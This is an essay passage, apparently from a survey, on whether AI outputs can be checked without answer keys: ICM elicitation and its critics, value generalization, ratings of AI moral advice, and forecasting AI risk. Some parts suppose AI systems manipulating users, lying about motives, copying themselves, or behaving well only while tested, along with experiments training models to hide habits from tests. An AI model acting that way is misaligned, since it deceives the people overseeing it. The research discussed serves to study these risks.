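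In the third task, the right answer was whatever most of four people preferred, so the score measures agreement with human opinion. The blog posts are a better test of whether a model can surpass its teachers, because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Five people hired to guess it were right only about 60 percent of the time, although their answers never contradicted one another.

To test whether the model was simply robust to label errors, Wen and colleagues also tried labels with as many errors as ICM's, but scattered at random, and these worked less well. A model can apparently learn more from labels that follow a single rule, even an imperfect one, than from equally accurate labels that follow none. This helps if the rule is close to the right one, but a model could learn a wrong rule just as efficiently.

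Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and a model trained on those labels supplied the rewards. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Another AI model judged the results, so they depend on its standards. People still chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest", and ICM was used only to apply them.

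Later work has made the results look less remarkable. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) reported that methods needing much less computation came close to ICM. On the task of choosing the more helpful reply, showing the model one example with a random label brought it within a percentage point of its accuracy with several correctly labelled examples. When the researchers ran the published ICM code on this task, the labels reached about 75 percent accuracy and then fell to 46 percent before the run finished, and someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop it.

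They also suspect that the set of common misconceptions leaks information. Its consistency rule groups answers that have the same correct label, so one obviously false answer can reveal that the others in its group are false. When they used more than ten times as many examples on two of the tasks, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while the simpler methods mostly gained less or nothing. They did not test whether ICM would also fall behind.

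### A hidden preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, generated pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word "sun", and always counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun, so ICM could not have discovered this preference. It presumably found some other coherent way to rank the poems. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can elicit only concepts that are *salient*, or prominent, in the pretrained model. This limitation is harmless if the aim is to learn what people commonly mean by "correct arithmetic", but it matters more for a word like "wrong", because the most prominent idea of wrongness in human writing may be mistaken.

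A commenter on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, which announced the method, tried it on everyday moral dilemmas and asked the model to explain its labels. The model described one group as restraint, self-care and keeping to principles, and the other as assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. This is a sensible way to sort dilemmas, but it doesn't separate right from wrong, since restraint can be right in one dilemma and cowardly in another.

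### Agreeing with the crowd

ICM does better when people largely agree. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to moral claims, for example that quitting a job without notice is polite. On about 2,000 items from the Norm Bank collection, its labels matched the crowd's verdict at least 81 percent of the time for all four models tested. On a second benchmark, ETHICS, it raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 65 to 86 percent on common-sense morality, but only from 52 to 60 percent on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant.

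The correct answers in these tests came from crowds. Norm Bank is meant to describe what people think, not to guide what they should think. ETHICS excludes items on which its raters disagreed too much. The tests therefore consist largely of easy questions, which a pretender can answer as well as an expert.

ICM can find coherent answers for both sides of a disputed question. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used it to label survey questions as a member of a particular group would answer them, without any of the group's real answers. Given these labels as examples, a model predicted the majority answers of American political groups on new questions 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 81.0 percent when the examples came from the survey itself. For countries, the figures were 71.7 and 71.2 percent. Using labels that were equally accurate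 but less coherent lowered accuracy by about eight points on both surveys. The method did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria and Russia, and it made those for Brazil worse.

Predictions improved for both Democrats and Republicans. The same pretrained model can therefore produce two coherent but conflicting sets of political opinions, depending on which party the prompt names. Survey data can show whether ICM has described Republicans' opinions accurately, but neither the survey nor the coherence of the labels can show whether those opinions are right. A developer who asks for the "better" policy without naming a party will still get a coherent set of opinions, and may not realize whose they are.

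### Three harder conditions

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because truth is the most prominent feature in the data, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. In February 2026 they reported tests without these advantages. ICM required too much compute to include, so they tested several kinds of probe and a less demanding substitute, which repeatedly feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples.

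In the first test, the researchers paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each mathematics problem and added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was probably the most prominent of these features in the model, and the methods' labels partly reflected it instead of the mathematics. In another experiment, the researchers used the methods to label politicians' statements as true or false. For all but one type of method, the labels matched whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing more closely than whether it was true.

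Next they varied the mix of safe and malicious sequences of computer commands in the training examples. A developer looking for rare sabotage will have mostly safe examples. When at least 99 percent of the examples were safe, no method that learned from them ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A probe trained on an easy task with known answers, deciding which of two numbers is larger, reached 87 percent with a large model but only 67 percent with a small one. Some probes for correct mathematics, however, worked as well or better after training on only wrong solutions.

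The last test mixed mathematics with political claims, such as that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. Canavan and colleagues wanted confident scores on the mathematics and intermediate scores on the politics. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. This share would be 50 percent if a method scored the two subjects alike, and close to 100 percent if it gave confident scores only on the mathematics. None of the methods that worked without labels for the task reached 60 percent, even though some did well on the mathematics. A novice could not have used the confidence of these methods' scores to tell which answers had a factual basis.

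The researchers hoped to overcome these problems by combining many probes or by adding some training on easy labelled questions, but each helped only sometimes. They warn that failures in real use could go unnoticed, because the people who most need such a method have no correct answers to compare with its output.

### Coherence as a preference for simple answers

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability a model gives the whole set, with each answer conditioned on those before it. ICM's mutual predictability is a similar measure that conditions each answer on all the others.

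In one example, a model predicts which sauces a person uses. For burgers, the probability is 35 percent for mustard and 30 percent for mayonnaise. For fries, it is 35 percent for ketchup and 30 percent for mayonnaise. But everyone who puts mayonnaise on one puts it on the other, so the probability of mayonnaise on both is also 30 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Someone answering each question separately would choose mustard and ketchup, while someone seeking coherence would choose mayonnaise for both.

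A more probable set of answers also has a shorter description in a code based on the model's predictions. Seeking coherence is therefore a form of *regularization*, the standard practice in statistics of penalizing complicated explanations so that a model does not fit accidents in its data. Suppose that correct labels are available for *N* questions chosen at random, and that the full set of right answers takes *L* bits to describe. If one chooses the answers that best balance fitting the labels against a short description, then with probability 1 − *δ*,

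accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4*L* + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/*δ*)) / *N*).

If *L* is 100 bits and *δ* is 0.05, 10,000 labels guarantee an accuracy of about 80 percent, but 400 are too few for any guarantee. The guarantee thus depends on having correct labels, which ICM was meant to do without. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model already contains the supervision because its training text includes so many true statements. They conjecture, but have not proved, that seeking coherence alone can therefore achieve the same result.

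The theory also assumes that the order in which a model sees examples does not affect its predictions, which is only roughly true, and that the right answers are more coherent, as measured by the model, than the answers it typically gives. Qiu and colleagues accept that if the second assumption fails, the search may settle on something "coherent-but-false". They proved that a model closer to the source of the right answers gives a better worst-case guarantee, but they did not compare coherence with other kinds of regularization in practice.

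In one of their experiments, a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 25 to 36 percent over 40 rounds of making its answers more coherent. The best round in each run averaged 46 percent, so here too it would have helped to know when to stop. In the other experiment, which they describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve questions about science and four from people in distress. After 2,048 rounds, the science answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones without getting better, and the model called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation to explore".

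Qiu and colleagues are optimistic about applying coherence training to ethics. They argue that people came to see slavery as wrong because it conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But a slaveholder could also remove that conflict by denying that the rights were universal, and many did. A model trained for coherence could resolve the conflict either way, depending on the text it learned from.

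### A test with sealed answers

In all the successful experiments, researchers already had answers to check the labels against. A more convincing test would use questions whose answers neither the model nor the people running the method could know, and on which prevailing opinion was often wrong.

One team could train a model only on medical writing from before 1828, when Pierre Louis published his figures on bloodletting, and have ICM label claims about which treatments save lives. A second team would hold the modern evidence and score the labels. The first team would have to choose the wording, the settings and the stopping point in advance. The test set should include many more false claims than true ones, and some questions that have no factual answer. For comparison, another set of labels would record what most physicians of the time believed.

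If ICM labeled bloodletting ineffective and quinine effective for malaria, and was as accurate on other treatments, it would have found something in the texts that the medical profession had missed. If it labeled both effective, it would only have reproduced the profession's beliefs. There may be too little old medical writing to train a capable model, so researchers should also try models trained on text up to a recent date, and test them on scientific claims that later experiments overturned or confirmed.

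The same design works less well for ethics. If a model trained on the writings of a slave-owning society labelled slavery wrong, most people today would count that as a success. But they would be relying on their own moral judgment, as they do when they credit Bentham and Mill with a good track record.

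## Whether anyone can check how values are extended to new situations

*Value generalization* is the way a person or an AI system extends values learned on familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. People do it whenever a new technology raises a question that their upbringing did not cover. AI systems will have to do it often, because they will make decisions with more information and ability than any person has had. A team that tests a model on old medical questions can withhold the answers and check the model against them, because doctors have since tried the treatments, but nobody has an answer to check against for a moral question that has never come up.

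### Where familiar cases run out

Children learn about honesty from examples, such as owning up to breaking a vase or giving back extra change. These examples are enough to judge thousands of similar cases, but not to judge whether a chatbot is honest if it speaks in the voice of a customer's dead mother at the customer's request. Two people who agree about every familiar case may disagree about this one without either having misapplied what they learned.

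In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares familiar cases to a model's training data. To go beyond familiar cases, philosophers typically test a principle on unusual ones and then look for the fit between principles and judgments that Rawls recommended. This can overturn familiar judgments as well as extend them, as when someone who has always eaten meat decides that it is wrong.

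Carlsmith gives the example of whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. Most people have learned that they shouldn't torment animals and that doctors should test a drug before giving it to patients, but they may never have learned which matters more when the two conflict. Carlsmith thinks there may be no single correct way to extend existing morality to this case. People with different values will disagree about it, and people with the same values may too if they refine them differently. They may still want an AI system to extend their values as they would, even if they can't describe how they would do it. He therefore wants AI systems to be good at *human-like philosophy*, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, and disposed to use it.

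His other main example is manipulation by a far more capable system. Brainwashing is plainly manipulative, but people have no settled view about emotional rhetoric. Suppose a woman asks such a system whether to leave her job, and it can predict her response to anything it says. She will stay if it mentions her salary first and leave if it mentions her unhappiness first. Everything it tells her is true either way. A friend might also sway her by the order of his remarks, but he would not know it. The system can't just ask her which order would be fair, because her answer may also depend on how it words that question. In other cases, Carlsmith adds, there may be no time to ask, or people may be unable to understand the situation. He believes systematic manipulation by AI systems could be a disaster from which humanity would never recover.

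### A subject without feedback

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. Someone who wonders whether insects deserve moral concern can notice her confusion and reason about the question, whereas the machine-learning systems Dai had in mind extrapolated more or less at random. But philosophy is very slow, and some of its problems still have no final answers after thousands of years of work.

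They also can't tell how close they are. Mathematicians can end an argument with a proof, but Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical kind of computer that may revise answers it has already given. It might print "yes" on Monday, change this to "no" on Thursday, and then leave the answer alone for a year. If the computer does solve the problem, its answer will at some point become right and stay right, but nobody watching can tell whether that has happened yet.

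Developers could try to train a model to reason as philosophers do. Dai divides this reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in light of earlier arguments. A model might learn to evaluate ideas, but it would have few examples of people inventing new ones, and nobody can observe the changes in a philosopher's habits of thought. People also cannot yet specify what doing philosophy well consists of. So nobody could confirm that the model had copied enough of this reasoning to reach the conclusions people would eventually reach.

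A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building a series of better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with each other and with human reasoning the models had not seen. If they kept agreeing, people could start to trust them. Dai replied that all the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought of yet and so wouldn't know to test. Goldman's point about agreement also applies here, because models that learned from the same human writing could share its mistakes.

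Some pessimists about AI safety add that failed predictions help correct false beliefs but not unwanted values. If a system reasons badly about chemistry, its predictions will fail, and the same flaw will probably spoil its predictions in other subjects, so training tends to remove it. But a system that cares nothing about pigs can predict chemical reactions as well as one that cares about them. Critics of this argument reply that developers can correct values by penalizing bad conduct, and that their feedback can become increasingly detailed. For example, a model that has learned never to lie can later learn that it may lie to Nazis. This reply is convincing for cases where the trainers know the answer. In an unfamiliar case, their feedback is itself a judgment that needs checking, and if they are wrong, more training will make the model repeat their mistake more consistently.

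Carlsmith agrees that ethics lacks feedback, and contrasts it with other kinds of conceptual research, such as long-range forecasting. Nobody can yet check a forecast about AI in the 2030s, but researchers can grade the same forecaster on shorter-range or older forecasts. Ethics has no graded questions to practise on. Researchers can observe philosophers reaching a consensus, but this doesn't show that the consensus is right. Ethics may also be harder to teach. Carlsmith finds it plausible that alien species would converge on similar ways of predicting whether a new technology is safe, while their ways of doing ethics might have little in common with ours.

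### How much has to go right

He nevertheless thinks that developers can tolerate a good deal of error. If there is no uniquely correct way to extend human values, they do not have to find one. Teaching an AI system ethics would then be more like bringing up a child in a particular culture than like teaching it mathematics.

Recognizing the most dangerous conduct as wrong also takes no subtle philosophy. People of almost every moral school would object to an AI system that killed everyone, secretly copied itself to other computers or lied about its motives. A system's concept of honesty could differ slightly from the human one without doing harm, as long as the two agreed in the situations the system met, just as two honest people can disagree about exactly what counts as a lie. A system that merely avoids lying while it does other work is also less likely to meet strange borderline cases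 than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

Borderline cases often matter less than clear ones. Even if a self-replicating pattern in a computer program counts as alive, it lacks most of what people value in living things. People also often get ethical questions wrong without ending civilization. Carlsmith thinks a philosophical mistake is an existential danger only if it sets humanity permanently on the wrong path, as an early decision about who may settle other planets might. He suggests first building systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then using them to help with questions that need more careful philosophy.

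The argument about plainly dangerous conduct is the strongest of these, because it relies on moral judgments that hardly anyone disputes. The argument about borderline cases is weaker. People disagree about pigs because pigs resemble humans in some ways and not in others, but if a pig's suffering matters as much as a person's, discounting it is an enormous mistake. Correcting an error later also requires somebody to notice it, which took slave-owning societies centuries.

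Carlsmith himself makes an exception for manipulation. People can't put that question off until AI systems have helped them with the philosophy, because those systems would already be able to manipulate them, and anyone they manipulated might see nothing to correct. Reflection can also lead a system from a harmless starting point to plainly dangerous conduct. For example, it might start out valuing honesty but decide on further thought that other things matter more.

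In a reply posted under Carlsmith's essay in January 2026, Dai asked what would happen if AI systems became more competent than humans in most areas but lagged behind in philosophy or did it in a distorted way. He thought it would then be too late to pause. This scenario is plausible, since developers can most easily improve a model where they can mark its answers. Human judges might not notice the gap, because a system far better than they are at producing convincing arguments could win their approval with bad ones. Dai later added that there was a narrow way out if the systems themselves realized that they were bad at philosophy and understood what this implied. He expected them to lack this insight by default, though it might be easier to teach than philosophy.

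Dai also objected to the goal of having AI systems do philosophy that humans would endorse. He argued that philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that much of what they believe must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or have AI systems reproduce the whole range, mistakes included, and he found neither acceptable. Carlsmith takes no strong stand on whose philosophy an AI system should follow, which he treats as a version of the question of whose wishes it should serve.

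Carlsmith and Dai disagree partly about timing. Carlsmith reasons that a system better than humans at everything will also be better at human-like philosophy, so he worries mainly about whether it will choose to do philosophy that way. Dai worries about the period before such a system exists, and Carlsmith accepts that how early the ability arrives could matter a great deal. To find out whether AI systems are falling behind in philosophy, someone would have to measure how good they are at it.

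### Ratings of an AI model's moral advice

One approach is to ask people to rate a model's advice. In 2025, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist", in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

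The study measured approval, even though "correct" was one of the scales. The raters had no answer key, and if McGrath is right, they had no way to tell which adviser was the better judge of a contested question. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such studies with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out another weakness, which is that GPT-4o's training data may have overlapped with some of the columns. They used 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after the release of an earlier model, GPT-4, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a style example. They also recruited academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. People who saw both pieces of advice without knowing the sources chose the model's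 as more useful 57 percent of the time. The figure was 59.6 percent for the public, 51.3 percent for business students and 55.5 percent for the experts. Only 11 experts made this comparison, and their preference could easily have been due to chance.

The experts' approval would be better evidence than the public's if someone had shown that the experts judge moral advice better. Their degrees and ordinations do not show this, for the reasons McGrath gave.

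In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues asked 642 people to choose between a human expert and an AI model under three conditions.

| What people knew when they chose | Share preferring the human |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice and who had written each | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, but not who had written them | 46.3% |

The advice was the same in the last two conditions, so the seven-point difference came from the labels. Wine tasters who knew the price reacted similarly. A developer could use these figures to predict whether people will accept a model's advice, but the figures don't show whether people should accept it.

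Style may matter as much as labels. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about an earlier experiment in which people compared a model's moral reasoning with that of undergraduates. If people reward fluent prose, they are in the same position as the audience of the television debate on diesel fumes.

Researchers can find some faults in moral advice without asking whether people like it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes tests in which models preferred inaction to action even more strongly than people do. Unlike people, the models were also biased in how they answered yes-or-no questions. Such a bias could lead a model to answer "no" both when a man asks whether he should report his brother and when he asks whether he should stay silent. A consistency check would expose this, but a model could pass one and still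 give bad advice. Maier, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that people should not rely uncritically on advice from language models, because advice that seems compelling is not necessarily sounder.

### Checking the steps instead of the answer

Even when nobody can check an answer, someone may be able to check the reasoning behind it. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) call fields such as philosophy and poetry "semi-verifiable" because practitioners have standards for good work but struggle to turn them into a test. Their system takes an open-ended question, such as whether we should fear death, and builds a tree of the decisions that lead to different answers. The user might first choose whether to start from what death takes away or from how it feels to face it. Each choice leads to further questions until the user reaches an answer. The average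 tree for a philosophical question has 60 decisions and 140 answers.

An AI model then checks the tree by asking six questions:

1. Would two reasonable people who applied this step end up with roughly the same result?
2. Does the option that the user sees describe everything the step does?
3. Does each option correspond to a different step?
4. Are the options compatible with the user's earlier choices?
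5. Is any plausible option missing?
6. Does each question follow naturally from the ones before it?

When a check fails, the system tries to repair the tree. Ye and colleagues wrote the detailed instructions with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet, who each helped with their own field. On written test cases that had not shaped the instructions, the checks matched the expert's verdict 91 percent of the time.

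This measures conformity to one person's view of good method in each field. It can't measure correctness, because a single tree contains opposite answers to whether we should fear death, and both can pass every check. The checks are also less reliable on long arguments. If they matched the expert on each step 91 percent of the time and their errors were independent, they would match on all steps of a ten-step argument only 39 percent of the time. The same AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote, checked and repaired the trees, so it may have overlooked the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

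Ye and colleagues tried the system on 15 students, five in each field. The philosophy students wrote an essay with ChatGPT's help and revised it after exploring a tree. One had argued that two things can be identical without being indistinguishable, and came to reject the distinction between identity and indistinguishability. Another remained completely certain that we should fear death, but found an additional reason for thinking so. The AI alignment students wrote rules for how an assistant should answer a difficult request, such as a question about how to cheat in an exam. Afterwards, three were more confident in their rules and two were less confident.

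Such changes show that the trees made people think, but not that people moved towards the truth. A tree could still help a novice see which assumption an adviser's conclusion depends on, but he would then have to judge that assumption himself. The philosophy professor remarked that philosophers mostly argue about which questions are worth asking and which inferences are legitimate. Ye and colleagues had needed one professor's judgment on both matters before they could check anything, and a professor from another tradition might have judged differently.

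### Predicting what people would endorse

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish values developers might give an AI system that can be described without moral terms, such as what people prefer or would choose in a referendum, from those that can't, such as whatever the true moral theory requires. Social scientists know how to measure preferences, but Dale and Saad warn that being easier to measure does not make preferences the right target.

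A medical ethicist trained an early system called MedEthEx on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. She rated how each possible response bore on four duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and marked the response she thought right. The system then searched for a rule that explained all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the system could only approximate what this particular ethicist would advise, and that it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. Researchers could check its answers by asking her about the new cases, which would show how well the system had learned to extend her values but not whether she was right.

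Larger groups provide a similar test. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI models, the newer of which was GPT-4o, predicted the average ratings that 940 people had given to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the real ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral actions as better. A high correlation doesn't rule out errors like these. If people rated three actions −2, 0 and 1, and a model predicted −4, 1 and 3, the correlation would be above 0.99 although every prediction was wrong.

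This test, like Mahbub and colleagues' experiment with the survey answers of political groups, measured accuracy about people's current opinions. But Carlsmith wants AI systems to extend values in ways that people would endorse after reflection.

Researchers could also test predictions of how people extend their values to new situations. They might ask 400 people whether it is wrong to grow human organs in pigs, then give them the relevant facts, the best arguments on each side and a month to discuss them. Before the month began, the researchers would record a model's prediction of the group's final views. Suppose 60 percent think the practice is wrong at first and 45 percent think so at the end. A model that had learned only their initial opinions would predict 60 percent and be off by 15 points. A model that predicted such changes well on many unfamiliar questions would show some skill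 at generalizing values as this group does.

The model must not choose the arguments, or it could make its own prediction come true, like the physician who spread typhoid while diagnosing it. The researchers should also give each half of the group the arguments in a different order, since the order of dilemmas influenced even philosophers. If 35 percent of one half and 55 percent of the other objected in the end, the group would have no single view on reflection, and the model could predict only what the group would endorse after a particular procedure.

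A month is also short compared with the centuries people have spent on some moral questions. And the test can't include cases that people don't understand, which are the ones where they would most need to rely on the system. Researchers could measure whether its predictions got worse as the cases became stranger, but past some point they would have to extrapolate. A group's written opinions may also leave out part of what it cares about. In the sun-poem test, a model could not learn a preference that nothing in its data suggested.

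No version of this experiment would show whether the group's final view is right. If morality is whatever people would endorse on reflection, there is no further fact to find, and a perfect predictor of the group's view would be a moral expert for that group. If there are moral facts that people can get wrong, the group's view is evidence of them only if reflection tends to lead people towards them.

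Some philosophers doubt that people have good reason to hold the values they do. Dale and Saad give the example of a woman who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. According to *evolutionary debunking arguments*, natural selection acted like the pill, giving people values that helped their ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. These arguments are extremely controversial. Some apply only to particular values, such as favouring one's own species, which people would be relying on if they approved of experiments on pigs.

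Even someone who thinks that morality depends entirely on what people would endorse has to decide which people count. Suppose pig farmers and animal-rights campaigners each spend a month on the arguments, and the farmers end up approving of the experiments while the campaigners condemn them. Even if a model could predict both verdicts perfectly, its developer would still have to decide which one it should act on.

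## Whether AI strategy can be tested before the decisive outcome

The pig farmers and the campaigners disagree about what is right, and no later event will settle that. People who advise governments and companies on AI strategy also disagree about what will happen, for example whether a pause in development would make a catastrophe less likely. Events could show which of them is correct, but the event that does so may be a *decisive outcome*, which leaves no chance to try again, and a novice has to choose an adviser before then.

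### Why strategists get so little feedback

A forecaster who often gives a 10 percent chance of rain can check whether it rains on about a tenth of those days. A strategist who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10 percent can't run the same check, because the first AI systems to surpass people in nearly everything will arrive only once. If governments pause development and no catastrophe follows, she also won't learn whether the pause prevented one.

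A strategist's advice can also change what it predicts. A company may heed her warning and fix the fault, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. A government that believes her prediction of an arms race may start one. Luck can also make a reckless plan look sound. If the plan has a 70 percent chance of ending well, it will probably succeed, and its author will probably take the credit. Strategists therefore lack the repeated practice and clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think intuitive skill requires.

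### Two strategists who agree until the end

Suppose Nora thinks that companies' safety tests will keep working as models improve, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent. Victor thinks that a sufficiently capable model will learn to behave well only while someone is testing it, and puts the chance at 50 percent. Each set of forecasts is internally consistent, so a consistency check can't show who is right. Both also expect every model before the last one to pass its tests. A novice who gives the two views even odds and then watches 30 models pass should still give them even odds, because each pass was equally likely on either view.

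Even the decisive outcome is less informative than one might expect. If there is no catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 in Nora's favour, and the novice should be only 66 percent sure that her view was better. If there is a catastrophe, the ratio is 10 in Victor's favour, but it may be too late for anyone to use that evidence.

Now give them one disagreement along the way. Researchers deliberately train ten models to hide a bad habit during tests, then count how many of them the tests catch. Nora expects the tests to catch each model with probability 0.8, and Victor with probability 0.4. If they catch four, the ratio in Victor's favour is

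(0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶) / (0.8⁴ × 0.2⁶) ≈ 46.

If they catch eight, it is about 28 in Nora's favour. Either result would teach the novice far more than surviving would.

However, the experiment is directly about the tests, so Nora could lose without changing her mind about the catastrophe. She might say that a model trained by researchers to hide something differs from one that learned to do so on its own. The novice should therefore ask both strategists beforehand how each result would change their forecasts of a catastrophe. If no result would change those forecasts much, the two have not yet found the source of their disagreement.

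### What short-run records are worth

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he scored roughly 82,000 of their probability estimates. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did worse than someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance. Simple rules that extended recent trends also beat them.

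Tetlock later led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether a ruler would fall from power. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts across 200 questions. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed, so some of those forecasts came when the answer was already becoming clear. Still, the project found that certain people, whom it called superforecasters, repeatedly did well.

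The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 examined whether such skill extends to the distant future. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction. Three years later, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. The last four rows of the table show the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

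| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| AI's score on a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the specialists were further off about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast for that year was $3.50 among specialists and $4.50 among superforecasters. The specialists may have understood AI better, or they may have expected faster progress in everything. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals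 in neither group did better than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of past trends.

The correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero, so a novice who picked the most accurate forecasters would have learned almost nothing about whether to expect extinction. One side may still be closer to the truth, but questions on which both sides agree can't show which. The people most and least worried about AI had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, much as Nora and Victor agree about the first 30 models.

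The Forecasting Research Institute paid participants in its tournament for persuading others, but found that debate changed few minds. Estimates of very small risks also depend on how the question is asked. A commenter on the announcement noted that, in a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. A member of the institute's staff thought that the tournament participants were probably less susceptible to this effect.

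### Predicting what other forecasters will say

If nobody can wait for the outcome, organizers can score forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing people with good records into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to work hard and be roughly right does best by trying to find the truth.

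They tested the incentive on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions in early June 2021 about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID cases on 30 June. One group competed for prizes for being closest to the truth, the second competed for prizes for being closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third received prizes by lottery. On a scale where lower is better and the third group's average is zero, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. Predicting the panel worked as well as predicting the truth. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, it worked slightly less well but still better than the lottery.

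Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID. Such forecasts can at least cover policies that are never adopted. Forecasters asked how many people would die "if the government mandates masks" may imagine a bad epidemic, because a mandate is more likely in one. The researchers therefore told them to assume that the policy took effect at once and everything else stayed the same. They considered the resulting ranking of policies sound even in hindsight, but it could not be scored as the weather forecasts had been.

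The method can also reward a shared mistake. Someone who had predicted superforecasters' answer about the Mathematical Olympiad exactly would have earned full marks for saying 2.3 percent. In one of the paper's examples, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They can win by all saying zero. If they know that one of them always works hard, and that careful work leads everyone to the same number, the other two have to work hard as well. The second assumption is doubtful for AI strategy, since careful people disagree so much about extinction. In the persuasion tournament, the people best at predicting others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have had better judgment or just known how most forecasters think.

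Private information is also a problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent. But large groups don't help with facts that only an AI company's staff can see.

### Grading "AI 2027"

Some AI strategists have made forecasts detailed enough to grade. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described how AI might automate its own development and far surpass people by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. Their group, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65 percent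 of the predicted pace. For example, the best model in mid-2025 scored 74.5 percent on a test of fixing software, while the scenario had predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast.

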